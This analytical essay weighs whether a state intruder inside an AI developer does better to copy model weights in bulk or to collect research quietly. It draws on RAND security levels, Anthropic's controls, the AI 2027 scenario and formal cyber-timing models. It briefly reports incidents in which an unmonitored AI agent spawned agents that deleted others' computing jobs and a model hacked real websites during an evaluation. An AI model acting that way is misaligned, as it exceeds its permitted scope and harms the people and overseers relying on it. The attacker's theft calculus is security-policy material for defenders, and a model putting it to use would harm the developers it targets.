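# Steal the model weights or stay hidden: the detection cost of copying large weight files for an intruder with long-term access

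## What an intruder can take from an AI developer, and how well it is guarded

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models of their time. A foreign intelligence service that has secretly entered a developer's network and can return when it likes could copy a finished model in a single operation (bulk theft). It could also leave the model in place and take small amounts of code, documents, messages and data over months or years (quiet collection). Both depend on the same hidden access. A finished model is a very large file, so moving it out of the network may expose the intruder, and the developer would then try to lock it out. The detection cost of a bulk theft is the future collection that the intruder expects to lose because the theft raises the chance of discovery. Analysts disagree about whether this expected loss is large enough to deter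 a state from bulk theft.

### The model and the material around it

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training software adjusts the weights step by step until the model does its tasks well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

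A thief needs nearly all of a model's weights for the copy to work. To produce each word of an answer, a computer passes the text through the model's layers in order. Each layer has its own weights, so a copy with many layers missing produces nonsense. Developers spread the weights over many files and chips because no single chip can hold a frontier model. The full set takes up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes.

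Ordinary customers have no access to the weights and instead send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can screen, log or refuse each request, or close the account. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids these controls, and can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Two Anthropic products illustrate how much a model's safety can depend on controls outside its weights. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, while only invited organisations may use Claude Mythos 5. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two have identical weights, but the public version has a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who copied the public product's weights would therefore also have the restricted product's weights.

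Some models have no outside customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and which the company has no current plans to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

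The main alternative to stealing a model's weights is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the other model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American frontier models. Anthropic counts an attempt as a successful attack only if it uses at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes the copying model measurably better at high-risk tasks. Outsiders cannot gather that many transcripts from an unreleased model because they cannot query it, so distillation is an option only against released models.

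Besides the weights, most of what an intruder might want is small and scattered across the company, such as code in shared repositories, results in research notes, and plans and arguments in staff messages. Much of its value is in algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Training data is a partial exception because a full collection can be as large as the weights or larger, though a carefully made portion may be small. The other material is also still valuable if an intruder gets only part of it, whereas half a set of weights is close to useless.

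In at least one reported case of this smaller kind of loss, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. An intruder might also hope to find undisclosed discoveries, and a written account of a mathematical one might take up less space than a photograph. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, pointed out that an adversary who obtained the same discoveries, by theft or by its own research, could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data.

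### Getting in, staying in and carrying data out

An intruder has long-term access when they can secretly return to a network over months or years. They may first get in through a stolen password, a software flaw or a supplier whose systems connect to the developer's. An intruder who means to stay then sets up other ways back in, so that losing one does not end the operation. After that, the intruder may do very little for long periods.

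A defender can easily miss an intruder's entry, which may last only moments and may look like an employee logging in. Two incidents at Anthropic, neither involving espionage, give some idea of how long irregular access can go unnoticed. In the first, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The path stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company then shut off the access within 90 minutes.

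In the second incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. The agents' presence had not set off an alarm, although as far as Anthropic can tell they were not trying to hide. Staff discovered them only because of the deletion, and a trained spy would avoid doing anything so conspicuous.

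Exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of a network, gives the defender a similar second chance. The data has to cross the network's boundary to be of use, unless someone physically carries it out, and a defender can measure how much crosses without knowing how the intruder got in. A previously unknown software flaw may get an intruder past every check on entry, but the weight file is still just as large. Quietly collecting a few documents is much harder to detect this way, because they add little to a company's daily traffic.

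That second chance helps only if someone is watching the boundary. According to Mowshowitz, a model had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times during one Anthropic evaluation, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A developer has more reason to watch the machines that hold the weights than a test environment, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to terabytes leaving those machines. But it does show that outbound connections can go unnoticed for a long time at a company that takes security seriously.

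Quiet collection can also be detected. Anthropic is moving toward keeping 30 days of customer data for its most capable models, partly because some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless. It had to examine many requests together to find several cases in which attackers used customers' stolen accounts or keys against those same customers. These cases involved the use of Anthropic's products rather than intrusions into its own network, but a defender against intrusions who keeps records for long enough may likewise find a pattern in events that look insignificant individually.

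### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker that it would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy openings and make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
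| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For the kind of intruder considered here, the important step is from SL3 to SL4, where the scale begins to cover skilled government hackers. The levels cover both physical and digital routes to the weights, but they don't grade the protection of anything else. A developer could guard its weights to SL3 while its research notes had much weaker defences.

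### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

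Faisal reported that Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, since outside assessors cannot see every control or weakness and so may rate a company too low or too high. It is hard to tell from this evidence whether Anthropic is exactly at level 3 or slightly below it.

Anthropic protects its model weights under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. It first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and described the measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that the scope of these protections includes cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-day flaws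 (several software weaknesses, unknown to the software's makers, that the attacker exploits one after another). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of protecting against those attackers.

Anthropic declines to promise that its safeguards would stop the most capable government teams, which is narrower than saying it has no defence against states. A government team that relies on stolen passwords or known flaws would face the same obstacles as a criminal gang, and even a team with better tools would still have to get the data out. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's position unacceptable for a company that holds a model like Model 2, whose theft he said would be "extremely bad".

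Anthropic's report lists ten controls, which the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets out. Three of them bear directly on a bulk theft:

- an outbound limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time
- a rule that two people must approve access to the weights
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be located

The other seven make it harder for an intruder to enter the network, move around in it or stay hidden. They are lists of approved software, hardware security keys, individual device authorisation, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, network segmentation, central monitoring for unusual activity, and blocks on privileged operations from unapproved locations.

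An intruder who wants research notes also faces those seven controls. But the list has no two-person rule for reading a colleague's messages. It does have a cap on outbound data, which would delay a multi-terabyte file but do little to slow a document. If the list is representative, Anthropic has built its strongest barriers around the weights, which pushes an intruder toward quietly collecting other material. It is harder for outsiders to judge how strong the barriers are, because Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six.

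Anthropic also expects guarding its weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computers at outside providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more skilled. And as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation more difficult, other ways of getting a model's abilities without its safeguards become harder, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic gives no measurements for this last argument, but it fits the agencies' account of how much effort Chinese companies put into distillation.

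According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would require developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. These measures are costly and could slow the development of new models, which partly explains why competing companies have not fully adopted them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require them to.

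### Thefts that are publicly known

No state stole a frontier developer's weights in any of the incidents described above. The 2023 hacker obtained information from OpenAI's messages. In April 2026, contractors used Mythos Preview without permission, but The Next Web reported that nobody took its weights or breached Anthropic's core networks. The distillation that the American agencies describe copies a model's behaviour through its answers. In October 2026, the US lawmaker Ro Khanna warned of what Chinese theft of advanced AI models could do to America's technological lead.

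Capable intruders seem to be targeting technology companies and US government agencies. The security firm CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that China-affiliated hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify the report. China has historically denied allegations of cyberespionage.

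The absence of weight theft from these cases is weak evidence that intruders have held back. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know, or might know and not announce it. Undisclosed theft would leave the same public record as an intrusion in which someone patiently read research notes and left the weights alone.

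## Three views: stay quiet, take the weights now, or wait and take them once

We cannot tell from the public record whether states have held back from stealing weights, so predictions about a hidden intruder rest mostly on its incentives. A state with long-term access might leave the weights alone so that it can keep collecting other information undetected. It might copy them as soon as it can, in case it later loses access. Or it might keep collecting until a model is worth the risk of detection, and then copy that model's weights. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some have given arguments for more than one.

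### Stay quiet

The case for leaving the weights alone has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights of a frontier model make up a very large file.
2. The developer is likely to notice so large a file leaving its network.
3. A developer that notices the theft will hunt for the intruder and close off most or all of the access.
4. That access would have brought the intruder more than the weights are worth.
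5. So a state that already has long-term access does better to leave the weights where they are.

No one seems to have published this argument in full. Different people support different premises, and several of them would not accept the conclusion.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, supports the claims about size and visibility. Its fictional American developer, OpenBrain, keeps its weights in a multi-terabyte file on a highly secure server. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that by early 2027 Chinese intelligence would have had access to such a company for years. It would probably have kept up with the company's algorithmic insights and stolen code from time to time, because both are far easier to reach than the weights and the developer is far less likely to notice their theft.

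*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, shows how little an intruder needs. It takes the ten most important kilobytes of text, each about a paragraph long, from a developer's past month of research, and counts the defence as failed if more than one leaks.

It is harder to find anyone who states outright that discovery ends the access. Banerjee comes close in a footnote to *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which suggests that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might have only "one chance". But Banerjee adds in the same footnote that he would not be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard. Banerjee says the post was written hastily, and it works better as a list of considerations than as evidence for any of them.

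Most of the published support is for the fourth premise, that continued access is worth more than the weights. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China without the methods used to build it. He also argued that developers were already working out the techniques that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. They therefore needed to protect these "algorithmic secrets" from states years before they needed to protect their weights to the same standard.

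Each year, better algorithms cut the compute (the amount of calculation) needed for a given result to roughly a third, and Aschenbrenner based his estimate of what the insights are worth on this trend. If American developers kept their discoveries to themselves, he expected them to build up an advantage equal to having ten to a hundred times as much compute. By comparison, he thought American export controls on AI chips had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers.

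*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites a similar trend, in which the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the compute needed to an eighth. An intruder who stayed in a leading developer's network for those two years would get whatever part of that gain the developer had found and kept secret.

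Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND also consider certain insights "in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model". They reason that a thief can use stolen weights at once but gets only one model, whereas an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The researchers' example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it much more usable. A state that had obtained this method before it was published would have had an advantage that carried over to each new generation of its own models.

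Insights also stop giving an advantage after a while, some within weeks and others after years. A collector therefore wants next month's research notes as well as last month's, and a single theft can't supply both.

According to Banerjee, the weights reveal the model's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections) "but not much else". The thief would still not know how the developer had chosen and cleaned its data, or which training methods had failed. But if the developer had trained the model on internal research documents, Banerjee thinks a thief could recover some of their content by questioning the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. However, an intruder who can read the research notes directly has little need to reconstruct them from the model.

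The more intelligence a state is already getting from a laboratory, the more it risks by copying the weights. Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without giving evidence, that China had fully penetrated the American AI laboratories and was receiving "nightly downloads" of all their research and code. If this were even partly true, a Chinese agency that set off an alarm by copying a model could lose one of the most productive intelligence sources in the world.

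The argument is stronger for some states than for others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A state without them could still pass the recipe on or sell it. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic insights from American companies, but Russia has no notable AGI project and gets little use out of them. China has large AI developers and could apply what it collected. Russia would therefore lose much less than China if a bulk theft put its quiet collection at risk.

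### Take the weights now

An intruder can lose its access at any time, even if it leaves the weights alone. A routine software update may close the flaw it relies on, an employee who was helping may change jobs, or the developer may discover the intrusion for an unrelated reason. The argument for staying quiet assumes that the access would last, so it counts all of the intruder's future collection as a loss caused by the theft, when the intruder would have lost part of it anyway.

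A state may also expect security to tighten soon. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading American developer would protect its weights to level 2 at the end of 2025, level 3 at the end of 2026 and level 5 at the end of 2027. Dean adapted RAND's scale so that each level means a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing the weights within two months. The 2026 forecast was close to the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic that Faisal described, so most of the predicted tightening is still to come.

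Aschenbrenner also expected the American government to eventually find the state of AI security unbearable and demand drastic improvements, perhaps only on the verge of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). An intruder who foresees this has a reason to copy the weights before security improves.

Once the copy is complete, the developer cannot get it back. Changing every password and rebuilding every machine does not affect a file on a foreign government's computers. The developer cannot recall a stolen document either, but a document usually contains only part of the information the intruder wants, and collecting the rest requires continued access. A full set of weights works without any further access to the company.

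In 2023, someone put the weights of Meta's first Llama model on the internet against the company's wishes, and Meta could not undo the leak. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights, said he did not regard it as a major security event, since Meta had been giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. But it did show that a model's trained refusals do not survive such a leak.

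In the same interview, Nevo argued that the weights are valuable because they are a "unique culmination" of compute, training data and the developer's algorithmic improvements, which are expensive to obtain separately. Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Nevo expected costs to keep rising rapidly. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. A thief who takes the weights avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included.

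Using the stolen model is cheap by comparison. Nevo put the cost of running a large language model at usually less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The thief would need people who understand machine learning, and might need details of the architecture that can't always be worked out from the weights alone. Nevo considered these minor obstacles, and they would be smaller still for an intruder who had spent a year reading the developer's code. Quietly collecting information first therefore makes the stolen weights more useful, and Banerjee says an attacker who can steal the weights has probably stolen many of the insights too.

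One objection is that a stolen model soon falls behind as the developer builds better ones. Rodriguez raised this with Nevo, who thought its importance depended on what the thief wanted. In a contest between countries over whose models are best, newer models reduce the value of an old one, though a theft might still give the thief "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. If the thief wants the model for something destructive, such as developing a biological weapon, it hardly matters that the developer has a more capable one a few months later.

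Banerjee is more sceptical about most of the reasons for stealing weights. A country like Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete on price. Selling copies to other states might bring in more than $100 million, but perhaps not if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. Publishing the weights would hurt the country diplomatically, since the developer could easily show that the model was its own.

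Two motives are more convincing. A state could strip out the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Or it could steal an unreleased model and use it to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, GPT-8, that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it and ran it internally would get the same speedup, which would make it much easier to overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that did not speed up research might be worth less. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company keeps for its own staff, is at least the kind of model this argument concerns.

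A stolen model that can do much of the research would weaken the fourth premise of the argument for staying quiet. An intruder collects insights because its own country's researchers have not found them yet. With such a model, the state could produce more insights at home and would depend less on its access to the developer. It would still need enough compute to run the model and test its ideas, so the model would help China more than Russia.

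Although Aschenbrenner emphasized insights in 2024, he called a theft of this sort perhaps the scenario that most kept him up at night. In this scenario, China or another adversary steals a model that can do the work of AI researchers just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which such models improve their successors faster and faster. Even a country that had been far behind could then start its own intelligence explosion, and he thought any American lead would vanish.

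His scenario gives a reason to steal weights, but not to steal them today. The model he feared losing appears at a particular moment. A state that stole an ordinary model earlier, and lost its access as a result, might miss that model.

### Wait and take them once

Dean reports that at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other experts, and respondents were not asked whether the thief would first hold back for a time. *AI 2027* tells a story in which a state holds back and later steals the weights.

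The scenario is based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors consider the forecast substantially better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The decision to wait falls within the better-grounded period, and the theft comes after it.

At the beginning of 2026 in the story, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-1, which makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. Its executives realise that they now have more to lose. A year earlier, the worst case was a leak of algorithmic insights, but if China stole Agent-1's weights, it could do its own research nearly 50% faster. OpenBrain's security is at level 2, and the company is working towards level 3.

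By the middle of 2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and its leading developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership brings the country's AI research under state control, and the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They already steal algorithmic insights all the time, but taking the weights is a much more complex operation because OpenBrain has reached security level 3. The agencies think they can succeed with help from their spies, "but perhaps only once", since OpenBrain will detect the theft and increase its security.

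China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now, so they can start benefiting from it, and waiting for a more advanced model, at the risk that OpenBrain will improve its security beyond what their agencies can penetrate. They are undecided at this point, but over the following months they wait.

In January 2027 OpenBrain is finishing Agent-2. The latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 can triple it. OpenBrain decides not to release the new model and restricts knowledge of its full abilities to a small group of staff and a few dozen government officials. The Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years also know about it. Their long-term access therefore has a second use, since they can tell the leadership when there is a model worth stealing.

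In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the American government. The President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but too late. China's leaders recognise the model's importance and order the theft. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours, and China gets the weights. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails because it "waited too long" and had put too little effort into infiltrating the right places.

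After the theft is discovered, military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team, with preventing further weight theft as their first priority. In response, the President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has already isolated much of its computing from outside networks. The United States and China both reposition military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain later removes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, which limits outbound data so much that a similar theft of its next model, Agent-3, would take more than three months.

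The theft helps China a good deal but doesn't let it catch up. By August 2027 DeepCent is using Agent-2 and has trained it further, but the company is progressing only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less compute. It has not managed to steal weights again.

The scenario and the argument for staying quiet differ on what the intruder expects to lose. When China's leaders worry that they may not get another chance, they mean another chance at the weights. Nothing in the passage suggests that they fear losing their supply of algorithmic insights, which shrinks after the theft but does not stop at once. Dean estimates that 20 OpenBrain employees with access to important insights are secretly passing information to China in December 2026. The number falls to three in April 2027, one in August and zero by December. China therefore still has a source inside the company six months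 after the theft, even though the theft was discovered within hours. The theft explains only part of the decline, since OpenBrain also needs fewer researchers as AI takes over their work.

How quickly the victim would react is also a matter of judgement. Dean polled ten people, who put the chance that the American government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month at 46.9%. Dean adjusted this upwards because the government would be watching AI more closely by then, and assumed in the scenario that it would discover a theft by China within the month. The same group gave only a 32.8% chance that the government would respond by urgently raising security to level 5, the highest level, within six months, and Dean settled on about twelve months.

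After the scenario appeared, a reader in an online discussion criticized the idea that China would have only one chance, calling it naive to think that China could steal a leading developer's weights no more than once or twice. A co-author of the scenario conceded that China might very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or its successor, Agent-4, as well, and that the decision to include only one theft had been a toss-up.

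The author remembered two main reasons why China did not steal the weights a second time. First, OpenBrain and the American security agencies could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and, above all, much slower to prepare. Second, China was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so another theft would have gained it too little to justify the added difficulty and preparation time.

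Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had commented on the scenario before its release, guessed that China would have carried out more thefts. He thought it would have stolen the results of the later stages of training for Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights of one of them. He had become less confident that outbound limits would hold, partly because he expected frontier models to be smaller than the scenario assumed. He still thought a single theft was plausible, though less likely. He also noted that AI advances so fast in the story that there is time for only a few months-long operations. OpenBrain builds just three main models before its security becomes very good, so even two thefts would have given China most of them.

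Greenblatt and the author both assumed that China would steal weights at least once. They disagreed mainly about how well a developer can defend itself after the first theft. That matters a great deal to an intruder deciding whether to wait, because an intruder that can come back for the next model gives up little by taking the current one.

### Where the views part

Someone who accepts all the reasoning on each side could still favour any of the three courses, depending on the answers to four questions.

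1. How visible is the copying? If a state could copy the weights unnoticed, it would risk none of its quiet collection by doing so. It would also have no reason to save its effort for the best model, because it could take each one as it appeared.
2. What does discovery cost? The intruder might lose one route into the network, every route, or only its chance at later models. The developer's government might also retaliate, as it does in *AI 2027*, and a state that cares about this would hesitate even if its spies were safe.
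3. What are the weights worth beside the material that continued access would bring? A state with its own large AI developers can do more with algorithmic insights than a state without them. A model that speeds up AI research shifts the balance back towards the weights.
4. How long will the access and the race last? Years of further collection are a good reason to stay quiet, but only if the intruder can expect to remain in the network and the insights will still matter when they arrive. If a few months could decide the race, or if the developer is about to tighten its security, the future collection counts for much less. Waiting for a better model pays only if that model arrives before the access ends. The formal model of timing by Axelrod and Iliev deals with this trade-off.

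## Calculating when a bulk theft is worth the access it risks

Hidden access to a network brings an intruder nothing until they use it, but some uses are likely to end that access. American military doctrine calls this kind of trade-off "intelligence gain/loss". For example, an attack on a network can deprive an intelligence agency of a source it was already using there. According to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023), commanders should coordinate certain cyber operations with the intelligence agencies to manage this trade-off.

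*Operational decision-making for cyber operations* says few researchers have put such decisions into mathematical form, and it compares four models that might help. One is the Black-Scholes model, which traders use to price stock options.

### Axelrod and Iliev's model

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), asked when an attacker should use a "cyber resource", meaning a way to exploit a particular weakness in a particular target's computers. The resource might be an unknown software flaw, an insider or both, and the attacker might use it for spying or sabotage. If the attacker uses it today, the target may notice and fix the weakness, but the target may also fix it while the attacker waits. Axelrod and Iliev compare this to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. It may be worth waiting for an important event, but by then the enemy may have discovered the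 agent.

The model divides time into periods, usually of a year, and has five main quantities:

- The stakes, s, are how much the attacker could gain by using the resource in the current period. The attacker knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely different stakes are in the future.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
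- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does not use it now.
- The discount rate, w, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use the resource.

The attacker chooses T to make the resource as valuable as possible. Its value, V, is:

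V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV

Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period. When they do, the attacker gets the average gain G(T) and still has a working resource afterwards with probability S. When they don't, the attacker gains nothing for now and keeps the resource with probability P. V is on both sides of the equation because a resource that survives is worth as much in the next period as it was in this one. Solving for V gives:

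V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / ((1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. An attacker who acts only on a five or a six gains 5.5 on average each time, but acts in only a third of years. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, the resource is worth 5.47 to an attacker who acts on any roll. It is worth only 2.94 to one who waits for a six, because half the time it stops working before a six comes up. The best policy is to act on a three or higher, which makes the resource worth 5.77.

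Low Persistence favours early use because the attacker will probably lose the resource even without using it. In the same example, with P at 0.1 and S at 0.05, the attacker should act on any roll. If P is 1, so that an unused resource never stops working, the attacker should wait for a roll of at least four.

High Stealth also lowers the threshold, because the attacker gives up little by using a resource for a small gain if it is likely to survive. With P fixed at 0.8, the attacker should wait for a roll of at least three when S is 0.4, but should act on any roll when S is 0.7. If S were equal to P, using the resource would add no risk.

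An attacker has more reason to wait when the stakes vary widely. A criminal who sells stolen credit card numbers earns about the same at any time, so has no reason to wait. In international affairs, the most important events matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by making the six rolls worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, it is then best under their formula to wait for a four rather than a three. They warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may already have the means and be waiting for higher stakes.

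Axelrod and Iliev also considered what happens when more people search for software flaws. Someone else is then more likely to find the flaw an attacker is saving, so its Persistence falls and the attacker has a reason to use it sooner.

### Objections to the model

Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist, complained on a University of Kent blog that Axelrod and Iliev's model requires users to guess some probabilities and "measure some unmeasurables", including the size of the attack's effect. Axelrod and Iliev discuss four historical cases, but Boiten pointed out that they never assign values to the variables in those cases or use the formula for anything. Boiten still found the concepts very useful, and thought it made sense to talk about them going up or down in a given situation.

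Axelrod and Iliev do offer some benchmarks. Over three years, only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers were independently rediscovered, so a flaw that an attacker had saved would have had a Persistence close to 1. Attacks that used previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. But these figures describe individual flaws across many targets. An intruder inside one AI developer may depend on several flaws, some passwords and a helpful employee, and no one has published survival rates for such a combination. Boiten's complaint is therefore a reason not to use the model to predict a date, but it doesn't rule out using the model to work out whether a change in circumstances favors stealing now or waiting.

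Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, thought that the model's stakes were too poorly defined to be useful. They argued that people in a polarised political environment consider every situation to be high stakes. They also objected that the model's stakes do not depend on time, whereas tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. The model also has no separate term for losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm when Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone, so they worried that it might encourage attackers to use cyberweapons "early and often". Axelrod and Iliev did say that G(T) should include such losses, but they are easy to overlook without a separate term.

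Paulson and Griffin's alternative drops the stakes and the threshold, and calculates the value of using the resource at a particular time, τ:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t (E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ)))

The sum runs over every period t after τ. G(t) and L(t) are the gain and loss in each period, with losses written as negative numbers, and E denotes expected value. The attacker collects gains while the resource goes unnoticed and suffers losses after that.

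If gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, Paulson and Griffin proved that the attacker should use the resource immediately or never. The value then simplifies to w^τ(GP^τ + wR), where G is the immediate gain and R combines all later gains and losses. Waiting can only reduce the total if G + wR is positive, and cannot make it positive if G + wR is negative. This rule does not cover a state that is waiting for a better AI model, because the weights it could steal become more valuable with time.

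They also let the gains rise or fall at random from one step to the next. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten steps, the best time to act was typically the last step if the gains moved by 5 at a time, and usually about the first step if they moved by 50. However, they picked the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run, which no real attacker can do. The direction of the effect also depends on the model's other values. With values meant to represent the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, immediate use was the best choice less often when the gains moved more.

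Another problem is that the equation reduces the immediate gain by the chance that the resource stopped working during the wait, but does not reduce the later gains and losses in the same way. Under the equation, an attacker who waits can therefore keep collecting from a resource that no longer works. This probably helps explain why a large change in Persistence made little difference in one of the paper's examples.

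### A calculation for an intruder who is already inside

In both of these models, the attacker gains nothing while waiting, but a hidden intruder at an AI developer can collect code, messages and research notes the whole time. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such an intruder can use the same access quietly for a small regular gain or in a bulk theft for a large one.

The simple version below is an original illustration that includes the regular gain. Its numbers are invented, and it measures all values in months of quiet collection. It has five inputs:

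- v is the value of a month of quiet collection, which is 1 by definition.
- h is the chance each month that the intruder loses the access anyway, without attempting a bulk theft.
- W is the value of the weights.
- q is the chance that the intruder manages to copy them completely.
- d is the chance that the attempt destroys the access, whether or not the copy is complete.

An intruder who stays quiet collects v this month, has a 1 − h chance of collecting it again next month, and so on. Adding up all the months gives the value of continued access, C:

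C = v/h

An intruder who attempts the theft gets weights worth qW on average, and keeps the access with probability 1 − d. The detection cost is therefore dC, and the theft pays when:

qW > dC

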